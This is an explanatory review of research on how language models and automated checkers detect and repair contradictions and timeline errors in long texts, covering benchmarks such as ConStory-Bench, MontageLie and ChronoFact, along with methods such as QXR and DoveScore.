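| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because its stories were about an eighth of the requested length. In the models that Li, Guo and colleagues examined, errors rose roughly in line with length. The checker counted about one error for every eleven GPT-5 stories, and stronger models have appeared since.

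The real rates are probably higher, because the checker misses many errors. To test it, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with five planted errors each. The checker found 55% of the 1,000 planted errors, and 88% of its reports matched one. The second figure may not hold for stories that contain hardly any errors. Some of the reports that didn't match may have identified real mistakes by the model that wrote the stories.

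Two professional novelists read the same 200 stories and found far fewer errors than the checker did. The paper's table gives their average as 13.9% of the planted errors, but its text gives their result as 17.1%. Either the paper contradicts itself or the two figures measure different things.

Conflicting passages in the stories could be far apart. Contradictions about geography came on average 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For switches of narrator, the average gap was only 5%. Contradictions clustered around the middle of the stories and usually conflicted with facts established in the first third. In two open models, a measure of uncertainty about the next word was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors. A writing system could therefore recheck its text where this uncertainty is high.

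Invented stories have no real facts to check against, so the benchmark measures only whether a model keeps to what it has already written. A biography could pass the same test with every date wrong, as long as the dates agreed with each other. The rates also may not carry over to factual writing, because a biographer draws on facts from outside the text, while a storyteller has to remember invented ones. Li, Guo and colleagues add that their checker can't tell a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as a surprise ending.

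There is less evidence on non-fiction. *ReportLogic* (2026) examines research reports written by AI agents that often lost in comparisons of logical quality. One recurring fault was numbers that were reasonable individually but had not been reconciled across the report. *TVIR* (2026), another benchmark for such reports, uses a whole-text judge to count the contradictions in each one. The judge is told to ignore whether statements are true, so a low count shows only that the report is internally consistent.

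### Comparing pairs or reading the whole text

There are two basic ways to look for contradictions. A pair checker compares every sentence with every other sentence to detect conflicts, while a whole-text judge reads the entire text at once.

Comparing every pair of sentences in a short document is now cheap, though cost used to be the obvious objection to it. The average ContraDoc document has about 38 sentences and therefore 703 pairs. Perplexity Decider costs $0.02 per million input tokens, so if each comparison takes 200 tokens, checking the whole document costs about $0.003. Liu, Xue and colleagues paid about as much for an average verdict from GPT-6 Sol on whether a text was consistent. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A 9,000-word story has perhaps 600 sentences and nearly 180,000 pairs, which would cost about 70 cents to check.

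False alarms grow just as fast. If a checker wrongly reports a conflict in a share $q$ of consistent pairs, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a consistent text of $n$ sentences is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50% for a text of 38 sentences. For the 600-sentence story, it is practically certain, and the checker would raise about 180 false alarms.

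Semnani and colleagues' experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. They compared two ways of checking a claim against 20 retrieved passages. In one, the model judged each passage separately, and a single conflict was enough to reject the claim. In the other, it read all the passages together. Judging from the published accuracy and F1 scores, o3-mini flagged about 90% of inconsistent claims and 44% of consistent ones when it judged the passages separately, compared with 82% and 27% when it read them together. With GPT-4o, the two methods performed about equally.

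Many false alarms occur because the checker lacks context. All the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also reported conflicts between figures from different years when the claims gave no date, between rounded and exact numbers, and between the Japanese and English titles of an album. It sometimes treated two people's opposing beliefs as a contradiction in Wikipedia. A pair checker is especially prone to such mistakes because the two sentences it compares usually don't include the one that explains the difference. Decontextualisation helps only if the rewriter adds the right detail.

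A judge that reads the whole text can see the explanation, but it has to find the conflict itself. When Li, Raheja and Kumar pointed out one of two conflicting sentences in ContraDoc, GPT-4 found the other 77% of the time. A judge may also stop too early. Tan and colleagues joined documents so that each text contained two planted sentences, and collected several answers from GPT-4o for each text. The sentences it quoted across all its answers included both planted ones in only about 5% of the texts.

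Systems can combine the two methods by choosing which pairs to compare, as the ConStory-Bench checker does. *LegalWiz* (2025) does this for long legal documents. A fast search picks out pairs of passages that are likely to conflict, a slower step tests them, and people confirm the results. The annotators agreed in about 95% of cases. This division of labour suits people, who can judge a conflict well once they are shown it but are poor at finding one. In Semnani and colleagues' study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots. The weak point is the search, because the later steps cannot catch a conflict that it misses.

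Comparing claims in pairs also can't reveal a conflict that appears only when a reader combines three or more. A judge that reads the whole text could find one in principle, but Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) give some reason for doubt in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. They gave 16 open-weight models short chains of rules, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", together with the fact that A holds. Another statement denied a step in the middle of the chain. The models had to say whether the last step was true, false or indeterminate, and "indeterminate" counted as correct. Models tuned to follow instructions scored close to zero, and models trained to reason did better but remained unreliable. But the prompt didn't include instructions for conflicting rules, so some models may have noticed the conflict and answered "true" anyway.

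## Claims that agree in pairs but not all together

Suppose that a company history makes three claims in three different chapters:

- Inge Holm founded the firm in 1990.
- Holm was 25 when she founded the firm.
- Holm was born in 1970.

Any two of these claims can be true together. If Holm founded the firm in 1990 at the age of 25, she was born in 1964 or 1965. If she was born in 1970 and founded it at 25, the year was 1995 or 1996. If she was born in 1970 and founded it in 1990, she was 19 or 20. But the three claims cannot all be true, and a checker that compares claims two at a time will miss the error even if it judges every pair correctly.

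The three claims form a minimal conflicting set because they cannot all be true, but removing any one resolves the conflict. He and colleagues use the term from logic, "minimal unsatisfiable subset". If the history also includes the claim that the firm makes bicycle bells, the four claims are still inconsistent, but the set is no longer minimal, because removing the claim about bells leaves the conflict in place. Two claims that contradict each other form a minimal conflicting set of two.

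### Why larger groups are not enough either

He and colleagues prove that for every $N \geq 3$ there is a set of $N(N-1)/2$ claims in which any two can be true together, although all of them cannot. The smallest case has three claims. Say that Anna, Bodil and Clara each work in one of two offices, Odense or Vejle, and a text states:

1. Anna and Bodil work in different offices.
2. Bodil and Clara work in different offices.
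3. Clara and Anna work in different offices.

Claims 1 and 2 are both true if Anna and Clara work in Odense and Bodil works in Vejle. Each of the other two pairs of claims can also be true together, with a different woman working apart from the other two. But if claims 1 and 2 are both true, Anna and Clara must both work in the office where Bodil does not, so claim 3 is false.

The general proof uses $N$ people and $N-1$ offices. For each pair of people, there is a claim that the two work in different offices. Any two of these claims can both be true with just two offices, but making all of them true would require $N$ offices, one more than there are.

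This construction proves more than the theorem, because dropping any one claim makes the rest consistent. The two people in the dropped claim can then share an office while everyone else has her own, which takes exactly $N-1$ offices. Five people give ten claims, and any nine of those can be true together, so a checker that tested every group of up to nine claims would still accept all ten.

In another example from He and colleagues, the verdict depends on every claim at once. Imagine a caretaker's log with one entry per visit, recording whether the caretaker flipped a light switch or left it alone. The last line states that the light ended up as it began. In symbols,

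$$z_{i+1} = z_i \oplus x_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, N), \qquad z_{N+1} = z_1$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the light was on before visit $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the caretaker flipped the switch on that visit, and $\oplus$ is addition with $1 + 1$ counted as 0. The log is consistent exactly when the number of flips is even. Changing any single entry from "flipped" to "left alone" therefore reverses the verdict on the whole log, and a judge that overlooks one entry might as well guess.

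*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models including o3 and Grok-4 on logic problems of this kind and found them difficult for both language models and conventional solvers. Histories and biographies rarely contain such chains. Conflicts like Holm's, where two figures determine a third, are probably much more common. For example, a total may not match the sum of its parts, or an arrival time may not fit the departure time and the length of the journey.

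### Evidence on groups of three

Gokul and colleagues tested models on sets of three documents in which the third is supposed to make the first two incompatible. In their example, one document says that the Smith family always holidays in the tropics in winter, and another says that the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter. The third says that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 320 of these sets. Two expert annotators checked 40 of them and saw a conflict in only 17.

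Gokul and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are subtle enough to escape experts, but some of the triples may not be contradictions. The Smiths, for example, could live near a ski slope and ski without going on holiday. In another published example, about an artist, the first two documents are word for word the same, so nothing could make them incompatible. The models did worse on the triples than on contradictions between two documents, but a model that accepted a consistent triple was correct.

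Song, Son and Lee (2025) used logical rules to build the test sets in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, which makes the labels more dependable. A typical set states that a train arrives at 8 or 9, that it does not arrive at 8, and that it does not arrive at 9. On data where some conflicts need three or more statements, GPT-4o scored 0.493 when it compared pairs and 0.710 when it read the whole set, compared with 0.416 for calling every set inconsistent.

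Although that result seems to fit the theorem, a second dataset suggests another cause. Every inconsistent set in that dataset contains two statements that conflict directly, so comparing pairs could in principle find every conflict. GPT-4o still scored only 0.566 when comparing pairs, compared with 0.926 when checking whole sets. With pairs, it tended to label sets inconsistent, so false alarms probably lowered its score more than missed conflicts did.

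Song, Son and Lee also trained a small model to score inconsistent sets higher than consistent ones. It reached 0.981 on the harder data after training on similar sets, but only 0.432 after training on the other dataset alone. Evidently it had mostly learned how one dataset was put together, and little about consistency in general.

### Finding a conflict by halving

He and colleagues use no special training. Their method, QXR, only asks a language model whether a given set of claims is consistent, and the answer is yes or no. It works in rounds:

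1. Ask about the whole set, and stop if the model finds it consistent.
2. Otherwise, narrow the set down to one minimal conflicting set.
3. Delete a claim from that conflict and go back to the first step.

For the narrowing, QXR uses QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. Since Holm's age could be in one half of the set and her year of birth in the other, QuickXplain keeps one half in view as background while it reduces the other. Take these eight claims:

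1. Inge Holm founded the firm in 1990.
2. The firm makes bicycle bells.
3. Holm was 25 when she founded the firm.
4. The firm has forty employees.
5. Holm trained as an engineer.
6. The firm exports to Norway.
7. Holm was born in 1970.
8. The firm has its office in Vejle.

If the judge makes no mistakes and the program remembers earlier answers, the search takes twelve questions:

| Claims shown to the judge | Consistent? | What follows |
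|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | No | There is a conflict |
| 5–8 | Yes | It needs something from 1–4 |
| 3–8 | Yes | It needs claim 1 or 2 |
| 2–8 | Yes | It needs claim 1 |
| 1, 3–8 | No | It does not need claim 2 |
| 1, 5–8 | Yes | It needs claim 3 or 4 |
| 1, 4–8 | Yes | It needs claim 3 |
| 1, 3, 5–8 | No | It does not need claim 4 |
| 1, 3 | Yes | It needs something from 5–8 |
| 1, 3, 7, 8 | No | It does not need claim 5 or 6 |
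| 1, 3, 8 | Yes | It needs claim 7 |
| 1, 3, 7 | No | It does not need claim 8 |

QXR then deletes claim 1, 3 or 7 and uses a thirteenth question to check the remaining seven claims, which are consistent. Comparing all 28 pairs would have taken more than twice as many questions without finding the contradiction.

The saving grows with the length of the text. To find a conflict of $k$ claims among $N$, QuickXplain needs on the order of $k \log N$ questions. Over $I$ rounds, QXR asks at most

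$$O\big(I\,(1 + k \log N)\big)$$

questions when it treats the text as a single set. No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can do much better for small conflicts. With $\binom{N}{k}$ possible conflicts, it needs at least $\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$ answers to tell them apart, which is 13 for a conflicting pair among 100 claims. Comparing every pair would take 4,950. QXR's questions are longer, though, since many of them show the judge most of the text.

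The search depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly answers "no" to the fourth question and gets everything else right, the search will rule out claim 1 and report claims 2 to 8 as the conflict, although those seven are consistent. QXR would then delete one of them, possibly the one about bicycle bells, and start again.

Models can mistake a consistent set of claims for an inconsistent one. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested four open models on sets of statements about one another's truth. Some sets had a solution but were circular, so no statement could be settled first. The models labelled these sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching non-circular sets.

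### Deleting as few claims as possible

Deleting every claim would also remove every conflict, so He and colleagues aim to keep the largest consistent set of claims. They show that a deletion restores consistency exactly when it removes at least one claim from every minimal conflicting set. Any such set that the deletion misses stays in the text, and a text that is still inconsistent must contain one.

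Suppose the history also states that Holm turned 60 in 2025. That fits her being 25 in 1990 but contradicts a birth in 1970. There are now two conflicts, and both involve the year of birth, so deleting that one claim resolves them.

Finding the smallest such deletion is computationally hard in general, so QXR uses a greedy rule that deletes the claim involved in the most conflicts. This rule can only distinguish between claims when QXR has found several conflicts. In the experiments, QXR treated each text as a single set, in which case the published algorithm finds just one conflict per round. Every claim in that conflict ties, and a fixed tie-break determines which one is deleted. If QXR found the conflict over Holm's age first and deleted the founding year, it would need a second deletion to resolve the conflict involving her sixtieth birthday.

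### QXR against a single question

He and colleagues compared QXR with asking the same model once for the largest consistent subset. They built sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. VitaminC consists largely of small Wikipedia edits that change a fact, and each test set contained two to six planted contradictions. FEVER supplies true and false claims with evidence. The table gives the share of valid claims (those in the largest consistent subset) that each method kept.

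| Judge | VitaminC, asked once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, asked once | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85% | 98% | 81% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 98% | 83% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60% | 98% | 78% | 99% |

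Models asked once often delete far too many claims. Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the valid claims in VitaminC. Deleting both claims in every contradiction would have left about 83%, so it must also have deleted valid claims that didn't contradict any others.

The figure for Opus 4.6 probably has a different explanation. Only 65% of the claims it kept were valid, compared with at least 95% for the other models. Excessive deletion alone cannot explain this gap. An average set has about 24 valid claims and four surplus ones, so if a model kept 57% of the valid claims and all the surplus ones, 77% of the claims it kept would still be valid. A sizeable share of Opus 4.6's answers must have scored close to zero. The prompt required the full text of every retained claim in a fixed format, and answers that broke the format may have counted as failures. If a third of the answers scored zero, the rest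 kept about 86% of the valid claims, much like the answers of Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

QXR also leaves some contradictions. With Sonnet 4 as judge, 93.8% of the claims it kept on VitaminC were valid, which implies that one or two of the roughly four planted contradictions survived in an average set. Asking Sonnet 4 once instead left about one contradiction. An editor who cares more about removing contradictions than about keeping sentences might prefer to ask once.

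On FEVER, Opus 4.6 did better when asked once than with QXR, with an overall score (F1, which combines the two shares) of 0.989 against 0.964. Conflicts in FEVER can overlap, so a set has 4.8 conflicts on average but needs only 4.0 deletions. QXR may therefore have removed some valid claims by resolving conflicts one at a time.

A third test used RAMDocs, a collection of questions with conflicting search results. QXR improved the overall score of four models by 4 to 14 points, but Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher when asked once (0.882) than with QXR (0.870). Structured repair seems to help most when the model is weak or the contradictions are subtle. He and colleagues suggest using it only where keeping unaffected claims is worth the extra questions.

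These experiments do not test the case that motivates the theory. Every planted conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so a good pair checker could have found them all. A conflict in FEVER may involve more claims when the evidence runs to several sentences, but He and colleagues do not report results by the number of claims in a conflict. They also left out a comparison with pair checking, partly because 30 claims require 435 comparisons, although that many are now easy to run. The experiments are good evidence that halving beats a single question on many tasks, but they do not measure how often QXR finds a conflict like Holm's.

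### A consistent set can still be false

Deleting any one of the three claims about Holm makes the history consistent. If she was born in 1970 and founded the firm in 1990, only the claim about her age is false. QXR cannot identify which claim is false, so it might delete the correct year of birth and keep the wrong age.

When several deletions of the same size would restore consistency, He and colleagues' experiments score a system's deletion against whichever is closest to it. A system that deleted the true half of every VitaminC contradiction and kept the false half would therefore get full marks.

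Deleting as few claims as possible can even remove a true claim and keep the error. Suppose a history correctly gives Holm's year of birth as 1965 once, but elsewhere states that she turned 30 in 2000 and 50 in 2020. Deleting the true claim is enough to make the text consistent, whereas keeping it requires deleting both false ones. This kind of repair is therefore less likely to remove an error repeated throughout a text than one that appears once.

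He and colleagues warn that consistency is not truth, and that automatic deletion may suppress valid minority evidence. They propose giving each claim a cost of deletion $w(f)$, higher for claims from reliable sources, and choosing the deletion $H$ with the lowest total:

$$\min_{H} \sum_{f \in H} w(f) \quad \text{such that } H \text{ contains a claim from every conflict}$$

They did not test this version. It would protect Holm's year of birth if the year came from a civil register, but someone would have to judge the reliability of the sources first. An editor may find a list of the conflicting claims more useful than an automatic repair, because the editor can look up the dates.

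### Repair with rules and weights

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, had already tried weighted repair on simple facts about animals and plants. They asked a language model thousands of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a poodle is a dog, and recorded its confidence in each answer. They also collected 2,612 rules, mostly of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail" or "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A solver then chose the set of answers with the lowest total penalty:

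$$\min_{t} \; \lambda \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{1}[t_i \neq a_i] \; + \; \sum_j v_j\, \mathbb{1}[\,t \text{ breaks rule } j\,]$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $w_i$ its confidence in that answer, $t_i$ the revised answer and $v_j$ the weight of rule $j$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the original answers relative to the rules. Unlike QXR, which deletes answers, the solver reverses them.

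The model had classified a pine as a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Reversing "plant" would have broken further rules, including the rule that trees are plants, so the solver reversed "vertebrate". Over the whole collection, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%, and accuracy (F1) rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Consistency improved accuracy here because most of the model's errors were absurd claims that conflicted with many correct ones.

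The solver also introduced errors. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Many weak rules then favoured "cat" and together outweighed the strong rule against it, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

A biography doesn't come with a list of rules, but Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced handwritten rules with a model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, can therefore handle new subjects, although they tested it only on question answering and found that the best model for the comparison varied by subject. Because ConCoRD compares statements only in pairs, none of its constraints can express the conflict between Holm's three claims.

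### Translating claims into logic

Handing the claims to a logic solver avoids both the pairwise limit and the noisy judge. The solver takes a set of formulas, determines whether they can all be true, and if not, can name a group that conflicts. Holm's claims become three equations, with $f$ for the year of founding, $a$ for her age and $b$ for her year of birth:

$$f = 1990, \qquad a = 25, \qquad b = 1970$$

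A solver will find these perfectly consistent. It also needs a formula that connects them,

$$f - b - 1 \;\leq\; a \;\leq\; f - b,$$

which no author of a company history would write down. The translator has to supply every such piece of common knowledge, and if it leaves one out, the conflict disappears.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found this problem throughout a test on real confidentiality agreements. Each of five models translated a clause and a statement about it into logic, and the solver Z3 determined whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The solver was right 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as translator, and between 42% and 60% of the time with the other four models. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. The solver often answered "neither" because the translation lacked an assumption that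 lawyers take for granted.

Lawyers and logicians also disagree about which assumptions are allowed. When Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they changed 71 from "implied" to "neither". Adding a false assumption can also create a conflict that the text doesn't contain.

Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate, at 83.0%, when it read its own translation and gave the verdict itself. But the models sometimes reported verdicts that the solver did not return for the same formulas, so the reader got an answer that looked proven but was not. Kekatos and colleagues describe a related danger when the solver does run. Its guarantee covers only the formulas, so a wrong translation produces a "confidently wrong certificate" that readers may trust more than an ordinary guess. Even a correct translation captures only what the claims state, not what readers will infer from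 them.

Solvers do much better on material that suits them. Kekatos and colleagues cite VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) had models answer groups of about five related questions on scheduling, access rules and similar puzzles. After each answer, a solver checked whether it was consistent with the earlier ones. If it wasn't, the solver identified the conflicting answers, and the model revised its latest answer or, if that failed, withdrew an earlier one.

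With DeepSeek-R1, the share of groups with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%, while the accuracy of single answers rose only from 80% to 85%. A majority vote over 20 attempts at each question gave slightly better accuracy, 86%, but left only 63% of the groups consistent. Annotators judged about 93% of the translations correct, but Salla and colleagues had designed every puzzle with a matching formal version. A company history has no such version, so someone would have to write one before a solver could find that Holm was too young.

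## True events in the wrong order

Holm's dates conflict, so a reader can tell that something is wrong without looking anything up. An account that puts true events in the wrong order may still be consistent, and then only a source can show the error. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from the 2019 impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump. According to one account, the congressman Adam Schiff described Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff spoke. A checker that looked up each event separately would confirm both and miss the error.

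A text contains a timeline error if it misstates the order in which events happened, even if every date it gives is correct.

### The order of telling and the order of events

A text can mention events in any order and still be accurate, as long as it makes clear when they happened. Suppose again that Tove Aagesen joined the state railways in 1943 and designed the footbridge at Vejle in 1951.

| Text | Order it asserts | Accurate? |
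|---|---|---|
| Aagesen joined the railways in 1943 and designed the footbridge in 1951. | Railways first | Yes |
| Aagesen designed the footbridge in 1951. She had joined the railways eight years earlier. | Railways first | Yes |
| Aagesen designed the footbridge and then joined the railways. | Footbridge first | No |
| Aagesen designed the footbridge. She joined the railways. | Unclear | Disputable |

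The flashback in the second row and the reshuffled history in the third both mention the footbridge first. A checker that compared the order in which events are mentioned with the order in which they happened would reject both. A checker has to use tenses, dates and words such as "earlier" to work out what order the text asserts, then compare that order with the evidence.

Many readers would take the last text to mean that the footbridge came first, and some would also infer that it got her the job. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) sets stricter rules for annotators. They may rely on connecting words, cues such as "preceded", and logical necessity, such as a question coming before its answer. If the only evidence is the order in which the text mentions the events, they must answer "too hard to tell". By that standard, the last text doesn't state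 an order, so it can't have the order wrong.

Timeline errors also occur when nobody plants them. In *FABLES* (2024), readers of 26 recent books commented on language models' summaries of them. The readers noted chronology problems in 33% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best of five models, and in 62% of those by Mixtral, the worst. Newer models probably do better. Li, Guo and colleagues found 0.024 timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words in long stories by GPT-5 and 0.440 in those by GPT-4o. But these were contradictions within invented plots, so the result doesn't show how well the models keep to the order of events in a real book.

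### Building MontageLie

The reordered stories that FActScore could not distinguish from true summaries come from MontageLie, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. It has 1,303 items, about half from books and half from television scripts. Each item has a source text averaging about 4,200 words, a true summary of about 260 words, and four false versions of that summary. To make each false version, a program shuffled the summary's events by a set amount. A language model then wrote up the events in their new order, one at a time, and was told that each new event happens after everything in the story so far. When given the whole list at once, the model often failed to keep to the order.

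The measure of shuffling is the share of pairs that are out of order. For $n$ events,

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs out of order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If five events happened in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a text puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, two of the ten pairs are out of order (2 comes before 1, and 5 before 4), so ShuffleD is 2/10, or 0.2. It is 0 for the true order, 1 for a complete reversal and 0.5 on average for a random order.

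Because 20 events have more than two quintillion possible orders, the program uses a code to find one with exactly the right amount of shuffling. For each event in the text, the code gives the number of later-mentioned events that really happened before it. The order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 has the code 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the sum of the code, two, is the number of pairs out of order. A complete reversal of five events has the code 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, with a sum of ten. The program starts from the code for a complete reversal, lowers entries at random until the sum reaches the target, and converts the code back into an order.

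The false versions come in four levels of difficulty, from "easy", with heavy shuffling, to "extreme", with very little. As a control, a model paraphrased every text, true or false, keeping the meaning but telling the events in a different way, for instance as a flashback. A checker that looked only at the order in which events are mentioned would make mistakes on these paraphrases. In a sample of 200, people judged that at least 98% at each level had kept their meaning.

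The benchmark has the same weakness as the last row in the table about Aagesen. The model had to avoid unnecessary transitional phrases, so many of the false stories probably convey the order of events by position alone. The two people who inspected the stories found a changed meaning in nearly all of them, but one was an author of the paper, and a changed meaning is not quite the same as a false statement. A judge with a strict view of what a text asserts would have some reason to accept a few of these stories.

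### How the checkers scored

Zheng and colleagues report AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. FActScore, DoveScore and the first whole-text judge in the table all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
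| AlignScore (checks whole sentences) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Whole-text judge, Qwen3-32B | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| Whole-text judge, GPT-4o mini | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore gave nearly everything a high score, as expected, since the events themselves are true. GPT-4o mini did about 14 points better when it read the whole text than when it checked atomic claims for FActScore, so splitting the text removed information the model could have used. Even with the whole text, it got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. The smallest models did no better than chance, and within the Qwen3 family the score rose from 50.90 for the smallest model to 63.49 for the largest. That suggests a current large model would score well above 64.

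The checkers gave true summaries and their paraphrases similar scores, which Zheng and colleagues count in the checkers' favour. This is weak evidence of skill, because a checker that ignored order would also give a text and its paraphrase similar scores.

### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to keep the atomic claims and add a test of their order. A model first sorts the claims into events and descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts," whose truth doesn't depend on their position in the text. The model then checks every claim against the source, as in FActScore. Finally, it orders the confirmed events twice, once according to the text and once according to the source, and a program compares the two lists.

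Let $S_E$ be the share of events that are correct, $S_D$ the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and $\alpha$ the share of all claims that are events. The score for order is $S_{EO} = 1 - \text{ShuffleD}$, and

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha)\, S_D$$

Take the five events in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, and add five correct descriptive facts. Half the claims are events, all ten claims are correct, and the score for order is 0.8, so

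$$0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$$

FActScore would give the same text 1.0.

The deduction depends on how many pairs are out of order, though one pair can matter more than all the others. Zheng and colleagues mention a news report that puts police action before the protest it responded to. If the report has 20 events and swaps only those two neighbouring ones, one pair in 190 is out of order and $S_{EO}$ is still 0.995. Descriptive facts shrink the deduction further. The text in the example would score 0.95 if it had 15 correct ones instead of five. Such small deductions may be why DoveScore does worst at the extreme level, where a few mistakes by the model that sorts the events can easily outweigh the deduction for a real error.

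DoveScore's lead of nearly 15 points over FActScore is solid. Its lead over the whole-text judge is only about one point and could be due to chance, since with 1,303 items the standard error of each score is also about one point. At the extreme level, both whole-text judges in the table beat it. The better argument for using DoveScore is that the two lists show an editor which events are out of order, whereas a whole-text judge that returns only a score does not.

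### Can current models sort events?

DoveScore is limited by its sorting step, which Zheng and colleagues say most needs research. The problem looks largely solved for well-known events. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested models on ordering events covered in their training. Most models got the local order right but got the overall order wrong as the lists grew longer. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes at any length.

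A checker also has to work out the order of events from an unfamiliar text, and the smaller models of 2026 still have difficulty with this. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 narratives that place events relative to one another and rarely give dates. Five models had to choose the relation between each pair of events from 13 options, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right about 75% of the pairs it answered in the required format, and GPT-6-Luna about 73%. Always answering "before" would have been right for around 60% of the same pairs.

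Models had the most trouble with flashbacks. DeepSeek's accuracy was above 90% on pairs where one event simply came before the other, but it fell to 74%, and GPT-6-Luna's to 71%, when both the narrative and the list of events in the prompt put the later event first. Reversing the order in only one of them lowered these two models' accuracy only slightly, so a checker might avoid some mistakes by listing the events in random order. Of the four models that gave usable answers, three followed the order of telling in about three-quarters of their errors on pairs that the narrative told in reverse. A system like DoveScore that made this mistake would report an accurate flashback as a timeline error.

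Checking the sorted timeline for contradictions would not catch many of these mistakes. When DeepSeek gave the relation of event A to event B and, separately, of B to A, the two answers contradicted each other in only 0.3% of cases. Yet a quarter of its answers were wrong, and accuracy barely changed when Sakhawat and colleagues used a solver to make its timelines fully consistent. The errors came mostly from misreading the text and seldom from failing to combine relations the model had read correctly. These figures may change somewhat with better reference answers, since Sakhawat and colleagues had not yet measured how well human annotators agree on the full set.

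False alarms are also a problem in medicine. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that turns mental health records into a timeline of the patient's history. An AI judge checked 52 of the resulting summaries for events that were distorted or misplaced in time, and flagged 262 errors, of which human annotators upheld 39. The judge agreed with the annotators much more closely on whether a summary contained any error at all, so it could help a clinic decide which summaries to reread, but not which lines to correct.

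### Finding evidence for the order

The checkers in MontageLie receive the source text. A checker that has to search for its own evidence can also confuse similar events that happened at different times. For example, the footballer Georgi Andonov played for Botev Plovdiv from 2002 to 2006 and returned in 2009. *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) describes an earlier system that checked each event separately, matched his return with evidence about his first spell, and rejected a true claim.

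The ChronoFact system gives a verdict on each event in a claim and another on their order. One example in the ChronoFact paper is the claim that the Israeli academic Yossi Yona became a professor before he joined a party called the Left Camp of Israel. Splitting the claim into separate events loses the word "before", and the evidence supports each event. ChronoFact placed his joining the party first and rejected the claim. According to the evidence, he joined "whilst at university", which could mean as a student or as a lecturer, so checking the order takes some interpretation.

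Barik and colleagues tested ChronoFact on claims with three to five events. They generated the claims from the database Wikidata and made false ones by putting the events in the wrong order. ChronoFact reached an F1 score of 85.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o, but it had trained on about 40,000 similar claims and GPT-4o on none. Removing ChronoFact's verdict on order is a fairer test, and this lowered its score to 76.9. On real claims from fact-checking sites, the same change lowered the score only from 65.7 to 64.4. Either few of those claims depend on the order of events, or the order is harder to establish outside a database. In 82% of the mistakes that Barik and colleagues examined, the claim gave its times only implicitly, with words such as "thereafter".

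While generating the claims, Barik and colleagues also found a problem that could affect any checker that rewrites text. In one false claim, Nasrallah Peter Sfeir worked as a Catholic priest and then studied at university. The model meant to make the wording more natural wrote that he studied before becoming a priest, which corrected the error. They added a second check to discard such cases.

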